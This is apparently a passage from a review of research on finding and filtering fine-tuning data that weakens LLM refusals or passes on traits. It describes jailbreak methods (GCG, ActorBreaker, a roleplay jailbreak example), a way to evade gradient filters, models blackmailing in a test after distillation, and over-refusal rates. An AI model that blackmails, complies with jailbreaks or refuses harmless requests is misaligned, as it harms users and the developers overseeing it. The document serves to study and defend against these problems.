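*Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) derives this relationship for classifiers and uses it to prove that relabelling harmful examples lowers the test loss more than discarding them. The proof assumes that the examples act independently and that the influence scores are correct. If a score is wrong and the example was helpful, swapping multiplies the damage by the same factor.

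The OLMo results fit this theory poorly. Swapping should have beaten deletion for every method and every number of pairs, but it did in only three of nine comparisons, and never with 3,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise. That doesn't explain why deleting the same pairs worked better, since deletion adds no correct labels.

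### Biased labels in human feedback

People also make systematic mistakes when they compare answers. They may prefer a longer answer because it looks more thorough, or one that flatters them. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores can be used to find labels biased in these ways in a reward model's training data.

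They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences for helpful answers. In one version, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. After training a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, they scored every pair with DataInf on compressed gradients. The target sets contained correctly labelled pairs whose accepted answer was helpful and either short or free of flattery. They treated a training pair as suspect if it raised the loss on these targets.

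| Method | AUC, length | AUPRC, length | AUC, sycophancy | AUPRC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Distance between activations (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Random ranking | 0.500 | about 0.066 | 0.500 | about 0.042 |

The influence function did best, but an AUPRC of 0.237 still means that most of the flagged pairs had their original labels. The model's own confidence may have done poorly for the same reason as self-influence. Biased labels agree with each other, so the model learns the bias and no longer assigns those labels low probability.

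GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also found fewer of the flipped labels at the same false-alarm rate. Min and colleagues showed the models three examples and asked which answer was more helpful, but the instructions didn't mention length or flattery. A newer judge with a rubric for the relevant bias might do much better. For length, an even simpler baseline would be to rank pairs by how much longer the accepted answer is, but the paper doesn't report one.

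As few as 50 target pairs were enough, but the choice of targets again made a large difference. When the targets came from another preference dataset, the AUC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.620.

Min and colleagues also searched the original dataset, which had no planted errors. People reviewed the 100 pairs that the influence function ranked as most suspect for length bias and judged 47 of the labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. This is the paper's strongest result because it concerns real mistakes.

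Min and colleagues then flipped the labels of the most suspect pairs in the length experiment and retrained the reward model. When they flipped as many labels as they had planted, its accuracy on the short-answer targets rose from 49.9% to 59.4%, slightly above the 58.5% of a model trained on the original labels. With 50% more flips, it reached 64.1%. But accuracy on pairs whose accepted answer was long fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. The extra flips may have corrected old errors in the dataset, as they suggest, but may also have taught the model to prefer short answers regardless of quality. Part of the accuracy gain also comes from measuring it on the same pairs that had guided the search. They didn't compare flipping with deletion or with random flips.

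### When a label can be repaired

Swapping the flagged labels makes sense only if most of them are wrong. Of the 100 pairs in the human review, 47 had a wrong label, 38 had a correct one, and 15 were ties. Deleting all 100 would remove the 47 errors along with 38 correctly labelled pairs, while swapping them would correct the 47 errors but create 38 new ones. A person or an LLM judge could check the flagged pairs first, so that the developer swaps only the confirmed errors.

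Automatic detectors of flipped labels vary widely in precision. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several methods that detect flips during training, using simulated preference data. Between 83% and 94% of the labels flagged by its own method were wrong. PLC-DPO found nearly every flip, but only 30% to 37% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Swapping every label that such a detector flags would introduce more errors than it fixes.

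*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects it in proportion, rather than swapping it. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the estimated probability averaged 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. The estimates separate the two groups, but too weakly to justify swapping labels outright.

It can also be unclear which label is right. In a sample of UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, an independent reward model's rankings differed from 22.9% of the labels. In one of the five OLMo pairs that the probe ranked lowest, as most opposed to the fault, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a sarcastic review of a children's TV show. That label arguably teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. The probe mainly separates compliance from refusal, and a developer still has to decide which requests the model should refuse.

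A wrongly labelled preference pair is easy to repair because the better answer is already in the data. Ordinary fine-tuning examples have only one answer, so the developer has to replace a bad answer or delete the example. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) looked for misleading examples among 200 prompts with one answer each. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests with helpful answers.

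Their method first fits a linear model that predicts how likely Llama 3.2 3B is to begin an answer with "I can't". The inputs are 75 features of Llama's activations, such as one for violent scenes and one for ordinary questions. The method then simulates one training step on each example and estimates how the linear model's weights would change. This can reveal side effects of training on an example. In one simulated step, a refusal to answer an explicit question about anatomy mostly strengthened the link between ordinary questions and refusal.

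Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with and without the suspect examples and tested both versions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned on all 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Suspect examples removed automatically | 96 | 36 |
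| Suspect examples removed after human review | 96 | 28 |

Automatic removal made almost no difference. Removal after human review prevented ten needless refusals and allowed only one more harmful answer, which raised overall accuracy by 4.5 points. But each result comes from a single training run, and there is no random-removal baseline. Removing refusal examples of any kind might also have made the model refuse less. On this mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the linear model predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 68.0% from always guessing the more common outcome.

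## Harmless-looking instructions that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when none of the examples has a visible fault, such as a mislabelled preference pair or dangerous advice. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that models trained to refuse harmful requests became more willing to answer them after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions.

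Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can weaken refusals substantially. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 11% of the harmful requests in DirectHarm4 before fine-tuning. This rose to 25% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, and to 55% after fine-tuning on 1,000 from Dolly.

A moderation classifier flags few instructions that look harmless, so influence scores should be useful for finding the ones that weaken refusals. In the largest test, a filter based on gradient similarity lowered the success rate of one kind of jailbreak by 5 to 11 percentage points without a clear loss of capability. The filter also did better than an LLM judge, although the comparison put the judge at a disadvantage. It is still unclear what made the deleted examples harmful, and filters that use no gradients may work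 as well.

### The two-sided score

Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson traced the problem to a small part of the data in 2024. They paired a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, then paired the same requests with refusals, and computed the average gradient of each set. A training example with gradient g gets the score

**score = g · g(harmful answers) − g · g(refusals)**

An example's score is high if training on it would push the model towards harmful answers and away from refusals. Because the harmful answers and refusals are paired with the same requests, their shared subject largely cancels out.

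Suppose the first number in each gradient is a push towards compliance and the second is a push towards talking about drugs. The harmful answers have an average gradient of (3, 4), and the refusals average (−3, 4).

| Training example | Gradient | Product with harmful answers | Product with refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe in numbered steps | (2, 0) | 6 | −6 | 12 |
| A cautious answer about drug laws | (−1, 5) | 17 | 23 | −6 |

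The two-sided score correctly ranks the recipe first, although the recipe's text has nothing to do with harm. Similarity to harmful answers alone would rank the answer about drug laws first.

To rank the harmless examples, He and colleagues used only the first ten tokens of each answer. As Reddy and colleagues recount, fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. The selected examples included unusually many lists, bullet points and maths questions.

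This result shows that the ranking is informative, but it doesn't show that deletion works. He et al. trained a model on only the worst examples. A developer would delete those examples and train on the rest, which may include thousands of others that have the same effect more weakly.

### Why ordinary answers might matter

In ordinary instruction data, the assistant fulfils almost every request, so training on it may make a model more compliant. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for this effect in Llama 3 8B and found one direction in its activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another that separates compliant answers from refusals. The two directions were almost perpendicular in the middle layers, so the model could in principle recognise a harmful request and still comply.

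They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and gave it harmful prompts. Its activations moved clearly towards compliance but changed very little along the other direction, and harmful prompts were still easy to tell apart from harmless ones. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to recognise harm as well as before but to act less on that recognition.

The evidence is a correlation in one model. But if the explanation is right, there may be no sharp line between harmful and harmless examples in this kind of data. Each helpful answer would make the model slightly more compliant, some more than others. Developers also want the model to comply with ordinary requests, so a filter that removes too many of these answers would make the model less useful.

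### A small change on OpenAssistant

Kowal and colleagues measured both safety and capability on OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written and annotated by volunteers. About 2 to 3% of the messages are toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on the English conversations, scored how much each example contributed to an "evil" trait, and trained new models on only the examples ranked safest.

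| Training data | "Evil" score (0 to 100) | MTBench (multi-turn conversation) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | about 0.5 | 38 |
| All of OpenAssistant | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, chosen by the vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The vector filter, which measures how strongly an example's activations express the trait, gave the best results overall. Trained on a twentieth of the data, the model gained as much capability as it did with the full dataset and avoided most of the increase in the "evil" score. Influence functions and Concept Influence did worse.

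However, the safety problem was tiny to begin with. Full training raised the score by 1.8 points out of 100, and the filter avoided 1.5 of them. Training on 5% of the data also takes far fewer steps, which by itself could keep the score close to the original 0.5. Kowal and colleagues don't describe a test with a random 5% of the data, so it is unclear how much the choice of examples contributed.

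The test also gives little evidence about refusals, because Qwen2 7B was a base model with no safety training to lose, and the "evil" score measures malice in its answers, not its resistance to jailbreaks. The experiment mainly shows that a developer may need much less conversation data than is available, and so could be selective about which data to use.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues ran a much larger test on Tulu 3, which includes maths, code, conversations and safety training. They used SimpleLoRIF, their fast form of gradient similarity, to find the 20% of Tulu 3 examples closest to unsafe answers in the SafeRLHF dataset. They removed these examples and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

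They fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on four other versions of the data: the full dataset, one with a random 20% removed, one filtered by an LLM judge, and one filtered with He and colleagues' two-sided score. The judge, Qwen 3 8B, graded every example for safety from 0 to 5.

The resulting models were tested with two kinds of jailbreak. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the model's own gradients to adjust the string until the model is likely to comply. In ActorBreaker, another language model asks innocent-looking questions about people and objects connected with a harmful topic, then gradually steers the conversation towards the harmful request. An ActorBreaker attack counts as successful if any answer in any of several conversations is unsafe.

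The table also shows how often each model refused harmless requests in ORBench, a test of excessive caution. The last column gives the average score on six capability tests, which cover general knowledge, instruction following, school maths, harder maths, coding and medicine. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Data removed | GCG success | ActorBreaker success | Harmless requests refused | Capability |
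|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | None | 47.7 | 43.0 | 65.3 | 33.0 |
| | Random | 52.0 | 41.7 | 69.7 | 36.5 |
| | LLM judge | 47.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 37.3 |
| | Two-sided score | 46.3 | 42.0 | 63.6 | 37.0 |
| | SafeTulu | 37.0 | 36.3 | 65.1 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 38.0 | 42.7 | 70.9 | 25.2 |
| | Random | 40.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 | 25.3 |
| | LLM judge | 39.0 | 41.7 | 70.0 | 25.8 |
| | Two-sided score | 35.3 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 23.5 |
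| | SafeTulu | 30.3 | 39.7 | 67.1 | 25.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | None | 48.3 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 22.1 |
| | Random | 48.0 | 46.0 | 47.7 | 21.5 |
| | LLM judge | 46.3 | 45.7 | 57.3 | 22.4 |
| | Two-sided score | 49.0 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 22.2 |
| | SafeTulu | 41.3 | 43.3 | 51.1 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 11.7 | 41.7 | 68.6 | 50.9 |
| | Random | 9.7 | 43.7 | 63.8 | 51.2 |
| | LLM judge | 8.7 | 43.3 | 73.5 | 50.4 |
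| | Two-sided score | 9.3 | 41.3 | 71.7 | 50.9 |
| | SafeTulu | 7.0 | 37.7 | 66.5 | 51.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 22% in GCG success, is relative. It refers to Qwen, where the success rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, or by 10.7 percentage points. The rate fell by 7.7 points for the small Llama, 7.0 for OLMo and 4.7 for the 8B model. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 3 to 7 points, and more than a third of its attacks still succeeded on each model.

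The gains are modest, but SafeTulu had the lowest success rate for both attacks on all four models, which is unlikely to be luck. If the five datasets were equally safe, a dataset chosen in advance would have a 1 in 625 chance of having the lowest GCG success rate on every model. Some of the individual gaps are less certain. On OLMo, SafeTulu beat the judge by 5.0 points on GCG, but each figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

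The filter doesn't seem to work by making models refuse everything. Compared with training on the full dataset, over-refusal fell for three models and rose by 1.6 points for OLMo. However, all of the models refused roughly half to three quarters of the harmless requests in ORBench.

The capability results are mixed and harder to interpret. Qwen's average rose from 33.0 to 37.8, but random removal also raised it to 36.5, so most of the gain wasn't due to the filter. The unfiltered Qwen models had a standard error of 8.2 points on school maths, which suggests that at least one of the three runs went badly. On medical questions, the three small models scored between 19% and 28%, about the same as guessing, so they had little ability to lose.

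Llama 3.1 8B is a better test of capability. It scored 31.6% on the general knowledge test after training on SafeTulu, compared with 29.3% after training on all of Tulu 3. Its school maths score fell from 68.5% to 67.5%. Both differences could be due to chance. A developer could probably delete this fifth of Tulu 3 without noticing a difference in ordinary use.

Reddy and colleagues don't list attack success rates for the four models before fine-tuning. The table therefore shows that SafeTulu produces safer models than Tulu 3 does, but not whether, or by how much, either dataset reduced safety. They also used only one set of unsafe answers as the target, and the choice of target has greatly changed the results of other influence methods.

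### The choice of a 20% cutoff

The comparison with the LLM judge depends on how much data each filter removes. Reddy and colleagues tried several cutoffs on Llama 3.2 1B, whose GCG success rate was 38.0% without filtering.

| Share of data removed | GCG success, LLM judge | GCG success, gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

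At 5% and 10%, the two filters were 1.3 points apart, which is within the noise. The main comparison used a cutoff of 20%, where the gradient filter performed best and the judge no longer helped.

The judge probably found fault with too few examples to reach the 20% cutoff. It graded in whole numbers, and Reddy and colleagues chose at random among examples tied at the cutoff. At 20%, filtering by its grades removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different parts of Tulu 3, including maths problems, coding tasks and questions about tables. The judge may have given nearly all of these examples the same grade, so that the random draw took about the same share of each part. This is a simpler explanation than Reddy and colleagues' view that the judge reacts only to surface content.

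If so, nearly three quarters of what the judge deleted was a random sample. This would explain why removing 20% of the data with the judge gave nearly the same result as removing 20% at random (39.0% and 40.0%). A judge with finer grades, or with a rubric about compliance instead of offensive content, might do better. The gradient filter has an advantage here because it can rank examples that the judge rates equally safe. But when it removed 40% of the data, the model was no safer than with no filtering.

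### What the gradient filter removed

The gradient filter removed very different shares of the different parts of Tulu 3. It removed 7.9% of NuminaMath (a set of maths problems), 19.4% of another set of school maths problems, and 31.9% of a set of general instructions written by people.

The filter also removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two subsets meant to make models safer. Some of the deleted examples were plain refusals. In one, the user asks about trading illegal pornography and the assistant answers only that it can't fulfil the request. The filter kept a longer refusal about dogfighting, in which the assistant offers to talk about positive and legal ways to spend time with dogs.

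The scoring method may explain this. Reddy and colleagues measured similarity to unsafe answers but did not subtract similarity to refusals. A refusal on the same subject as an unsafe answer can therefore score highly, like the earlier cautious answer about drug laws. The reason the models became safer anyway is less clear. Perhaps enough refusals remained, or perhaps very short refusals teach a model less than longer ones. The deleted WildJailbreak examples were 21% shorter than the kept ones, which fits the second idea but doesn't establish it.

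The remaining deletions have no single theme. In NuminaMath, where the assistant writes and runs Python code, the filter was more likely to remove examples with error messages. In a set of tasks written for imaginary people, it removed simple requests for a Python function and kept problems that use calculus. The filter also removed English conversations at a higher rate than those in other languages. One deleted chat consists of "hi" and a friendly greeting in reply.

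Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, and that failed code may be an overlooked source of harm. They stress that these are only patterns in the deleted data. They propose testing the second idea by removing only the examples with Python errors, training again and measuring the attack success rate, but they have not run this experiment.

Other studies give reason for caution because their filters pick out a different kind of example. When Li, Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca with their own method for Llama 3, the answers in the 1,000 most suspect examples averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Just over half were written point by point. Zhang and colleagues found that longer answers to open-ended questions did more damage. But SafeTulu's filter often removed shorter examples than it kept. Both findings could be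 right because the datasets differ, but the patterns may also reflect biases in each scoring method.

### Filters that use activations or a different objective

Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF), by Li, Li and colleagues, keeps the two-sided score but replaces gradients with activations from a single layer. To choose the layer, the researchers scale each layer's weights slightly up or down and count how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill time". In Llama 3, layer 13 had the largest effect. Each training example's score is its similarity to 100 harmful answers at that layer minus its similarity to 100 refusals.

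The LARF results show that selecting examples to train on can have very different effects from deleting examples. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of requests in HarmBench, another test of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised this to 18.5%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that LARF ranked most harmful raised it to 39.0%, while the 1,000 it ranked safest lowered it to zero.

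In the removal test, Li, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of coding, medical and maths data and deleted the 2,000 that each filter ranked worst. Averaged over three models and the three datasets, 22.8% of responses to DirectHarm4 requests received the worst possible harm rating with random removal, compared with 20.1% with LARF. Task scores with LARF stayed within a point of those with random removal. On Llama 3 70B, LARF lowered the rate of worst-rated responses only from 56.5% to 55.8%.

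Part of the reason may be that training for the removal test updated only two of the matrices in each attention layer, which limits how much any dataset can change a model. Narrow task data may also contain fewer of the damaging examples than Alpaca does.

SEAL takes a different approach. Instead of defining harmful examples in advance, it learns a weight for each training example so that the finished model does well on a separate set of safe answers. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise

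L(safe answers, θ(w)), where θ(w) = argmin Σ wᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

In this objective, the slope of the safe loss with respect to wᵢ is the influence of example i. An influence function measures that slope once, on an already trained model. SEAL keeps adjusting the weights and can account for how examples act together, but it has to train a separate ranking model. According to *SEAL* (2024), a ranking learned with a small model can also be used for a larger one, which reduces the computation needed.

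Zhang and colleagues' filter, DataShield, scores each example by how far it shifts the model's activations along the compliance direction described above, much as projection difference does for the "evil" trait. The method follows from their explanation of the problem, since the shift measures compliance and not harmful content.

In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed another filter with the same name. They argue that a single direction can't capture everything that makes an answer safe or unsafe, so they use several directions for each. An example's score is the share of its squared activation length that lies in the unsafe directions minus the share in the safe ones. They average each example's score over three models from different families, then use the averages to filter data for other models.

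Three of the papers compare their own filter with random removal and with the two-sided score from He and colleagues. The table shows attack success rates averaged over all the models in each test.

| Filter | Tulu 3 (Reddy and colleagues, GCG) | Coding, medical and maths data (Li, Li and colleagues, DirectHarm4) | Alpaca (Wu and colleagues, HEx-PHI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 37.4% | 22.8% | 38.1% |
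| Two-sided gradient score | 35.0% | 22.8% | 25.6% |
| SEAL | – | 23.0% | 25.5% |
| LARF | – | 20.1% | 20.2% |
| SafeTulu's gradient filter | 28.9% | – | – |
| DataShield (Wu and colleagues) | – | – | 13.4% |

In every column, the researchers' own filter has the lowest rate. Rates are comparable only within a column, because the tests use different models, attacks and data. The two-sided score and SEAL did much better than random removal on Alpaca but no better on the task data, so a filter's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another.

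Wu and colleagues report the most impressive results. Their filter cut the success rate by about two thirds compared with random removal, and the models scored 68.6% on a general test of usefulness, close to the 69.0% with all the data. They also tried keeping every example and excluding only the riskiest passages from the training loss. This lowered the HEx-PHI rate on Phi 3, a Microsoft model, to 11.2%, compared with 17.2% when they deleted whole examples. The two approaches did about equally well on Qwen 3 4B.

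Reddy and colleagues compared their filter only with the older gradient score and the judge, not with SEAL, LARF or either version of DataShield. Their results therefore don't show whether an activation filter would have made Tulu 3 equally safe. LARF also needed less compute than the other filters that Li, Li and colleagues timed. It scored Alpaca in half an hour on one GPU, compared with three hours on four GPUs for the two-sided gradient score and six hours on eight GPUs for SEAL.

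Gradient methods are also vulnerable to deliberate evasion. The score from He and colleagues covers only the first ten tokens of an answer, so an attacker could begin with harmless words and put the damaging part later. Using the whole answer prevents this but brings back the noise from ordinary tokens.

### An example that similarity search missed

An audit of OLMo 3 7B offers some evidence that gradient methods can find training examples that activation-based methods miss. Li, Le and colleagues, who developed the compressed influence method LoRIF, looked for examples that two gradient methods both ranked first for many different prompts but that representation similarity did not find.

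One example was a jailbreak in which the user describes a future where "vanilla criticism" is an accepted form of literature, asks for a character's monologue against LGBTQ+ people, and adds that the answer must contain no exclamation marks. In its reasoning, the assistant mentions the need to be careful, but it then writes the monologue with a disclaimer. This resembles the fault in OLMo 2, which complied with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction.

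The prompts that led to this example included a question about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal case about negligence, and none were jailbreaks. For these prompts, representation similarity found training examples on related subjects, but one training step on those examples had much less effect on the model's answers. Li, Le and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak example taught the model a general pattern of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

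That is possible, but the audit supports it only weakly. The search targeted cases in which gradients succeeded and similarity failed, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. An example that ranks first for many unrelated prompts may just have a very large gradient, as probably happened with the explanation of linear regression in the 2024 experiment by Li, Zhao and colleagues. The single-step test doesn't rule this out, because a larger gradient also produces a larger step.

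A developer could still use such a search to find examples worth reading. In this case the problem is obvious from reading the text, and an LLM judge would probably have flagged it too. Li, Le and colleagues suggest replacing answers like this with safer ones and testing the model again, but they don't report retraining the model without the example.

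## Assistant habits that filtering did not remove

Some behaviours that appear during fine-tuning don't come from a small set of examples, so a filter may have no particular examples to remove. Rosser and Lee searched the ordinary instruction data of OLMo 3 7B for the sources of seven habits, such as writing in bold type and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They used EK-FAC and three methods that need no parameter gradients to choose which documents to delete. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, deleting these documents worked no better than deleting documents at random.

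Follow-up tests suggest the model already had most of these habits before fine-tuning. Later studies of other models found that replacing a few hundred answers can remove a trait even when deleting them has no effect.

### Seven habits and four filters

OLMo 3 goes through a stage called mid-training between pre-training and fine-tuning. It consists of 100 billion tokens with a focus on maths, code, instructions and written-out reasoning. Rosser and Lee started from the mid-trained model and fine-tuned it with a rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. They then looked for behaviours that differed between the two models and settled on seven:

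- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- validating the user's feelings
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each habit, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. EK-FAC, the activation method, a probe and an LLM judge each ranked all the documents by how much they seemed to promote the habit. Rosser and Lee then deleted the top 10% or 25%, fine-tuned the mid-trained model again, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned after the same number of documents had been deleted at random.

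Deleting 10% of the documents left the habits other than refusal about as strong as before, and no method reliably beat random deletion. Deleting 25% was not much better. The probe for ethical frameworks looked like an exception, apparently because training on its filtered data failed to produce a working assistant. That model scored like the mid-trained model on all the other habits too.

For the both-sides habit, the researchers also deleted more and more documents, following the judge's ranking. The habit weakened, but it weakened just as quickly when they deleted documents at random. The amount of training seems to have mattered more than which documents the model saw.

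The judge and the probe can find bad data concentrated in one source, as they did in the test with risky financial advice. EK-FAC barely beat random deletion even in that test, so its failure on the seven habits is weaker evidence than theirs about where the habits come from.

### "Your feelings are valid"

The clearest example is the habit of validating feelings. Of the 25,000 documents, only about 50 (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 (1.2%) contain the word "feeling" at all. Deleting 10% of the documents removes 2,500, which is more than enough to cover all 300. Yet the retrained model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before, whichever method chose the documents to delete.

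Rosser and Lee don't report how many of those 50 documents were in the top 10%, so it is unclear whether the filters removed them. The judge's instructions may have steered it away from them. The prompt included the rubric about validating feelings only as context, and the judge's task was to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference, hedging and uncritical compliance. A keyword search for the phrase, followed by retraining, would be a more direct test.

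Bold type is the easiest habit to find in the data. In one test, researchers stripped every pair of asterisks, the code for bold, from the training documents. The share of answers with bold type did not fall at all. A model can't learn to use bold from documents that contain none, so it must have learned this earlier.

### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee also trained models on only one part of the data, either the coding problems or the reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits appeared even without general conversations. Models trained on coding problems alone gave more liberal answers and presented both sides of questions, although few coding problems call for either. The habits of using bold type and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

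Refusal therefore seems to depend on particular documents. To check this, the researchers took the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding problems. A model trained on this mix refused more often than one trained on the full sample without its top 10%. The researchers don't describe a control that adds a random quarter, which would also contain some refusals. But the results from filtering, training on code and adding documents are all consistent with refusal depending on particular documents.

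This fits the SafeTulu experiment, in which deleting a fifth of the data changed how well models resisted jailbreaks. It is not entirely good for safety, since developers usually want models to keep the habit of refusing.

### Taught by fine-tuning or called up by it

There are two main explanations for the six habits that filtering did not remove. A very large number of fine-tuning documents may each teach the habits weakly, so that any large enough subset of the data is enough to teach them. Or the mid-trained model may already have the habits as part of an assistant character, and fine-tuning mostly makes it play that character more consistently. The coding result fits both explanations, because answers to coding problems could carry faint traces of every habit or could put the model into the role of an assistant.

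To separate the two, Rosser and Lee tried to bring out the habits in the mid-trained model without fine-tuning it. They started its reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in the reasoning it writes. Separately, they counted only the answers that a grader judged usable as assistant replies. Both steps moved the model's scores closer to those of the fine-tuned model, and for some habits the scores matched.

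| Habit | Trained on code alone | Mid-trained model, reasoning starts with "Okay, " | Filters beat random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No increase | No increase | Yes |
| Validating feelings | Present but weaker | A gap remains | No |
| Bold type | Present but weaker | A gap remains | No |
| The other four | Present | Gap narrows or closes | No |

Rosser and Lee also took answers from the published, fully fine-tuned OLMo 3, cut each one off just before the habit appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue. The mid-trained model showed most of the habits, but not refusal or validation of feelings. They conclude that fine-tuning taught these two and brought out the others, which the model already had. The test may overstate how far the mid-trained model already had these habits, because the first part of each answer came from a fine-tuned model and could have led it towards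 the habit.

Another experiment used the model from before mid-training. It gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and opening with "Okay, " didn't help, so it had no assistant character that was easy to elicit. With four times as much fine-tuning, it still developed mostly the same habits. The fine-tuning data can therefore produce them without mid-training, which counts against a pure version of the second explanation.

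Other results from this model suggest that mid-training matters. Deleting documents worked somewhat better than for the mid-trained model, especially for validation of feelings at the 10% cutoff. Training on one subject also reproduced less of the assistant behaviour. Mid-training includes Tulu 3, also a source of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, so a filter applied only at fine-tuning may delete documents that teach what the model has already learned. But models with weaker habits often also gave fewer usable answers, so part of the apparent improvement may just be the result of worse training.

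The habit of validating feelings is the hardest to explain. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it, yet filtering didn't remove it from the mid-trained model. Its signal may be spread over many documents, or the filters may have missed the ones that teach it.

The LoRA model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 and 14.5% for the mid-trained model, so its scores partly reflect whether it acted as an assistant at all. The experiment covered only one model family, and Rosser and Lee picked the habits by hand. Most of the habits are matters of style or political leaning, so the results might not hold for harmful traits.

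### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Harmful traits can also survive filtering. Developers often fine-tune a student model on a teacher model's answers (distillation), and the student can pick up the teacher's faults. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examines three faults in Gemini 3 Flash. The model expresses distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and uses blackmail in a contrived test. The work comes from Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, who supervised Rosser and Lee's project, so the two studies are not fully independent.

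In one experiment, the base version of Gemini 3 Flash was fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. The model doubted the date and blackmailed when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but did neither when trained on OLMo's original answers, which other models had written. The prompts were identical, so the answers must have caused the difference. Distress, however, depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the answers.

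They then changed the answers to only some of the prompts. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the doubts about the date, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to roleplay.

Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, largely replicated the blackmail result with open models. The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails nearly every time in this test. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model that rarely does. Conmy trained it on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts, 844 of which involved roleplay.

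| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with the roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with Qwen 3.5 9B's answers to the roleplay prompts | 8.7% |

The fitted-mean model from the start of this reference helps explain why deletion can fail. Suppose a trait is a number and each of 1,000 answers has the value 10. The fitted mean is 10, so every answer's gradient and influence score are zero. Deleting any 100 answers leaves the mean at 10, while replacing them with answers of value 0 lowers it to 9.

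This can't be the whole explanation, since replacing 4% of the answers in the toy model would lower the mean by only 4%. A language model can also learn to behave differently in different situations, and the replaced answers cover the situation where the trait appears. Replacing the roleplay with another model's answers trains the student directly on how to behave in a roleplay, whereas if a developer deletes all of it, the student has to generalize from the teacher's other answers.

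Conmy found the same with political censorship. Qwen 3.5 9B denies many documented facts that are embarrassing to the Chinese government. A small Llama model trained on Qwen's answers denied about 35% of these facts, compared with 1% before training, even after a filter had removed everything it flagged as related to sensitive Chinese topics, which was only 4 of the 20,000 examples. Adding 660 prompts about China lowered the rate to about 5% when the answers were honest and raised it to 48% when the answers came from Qwen.

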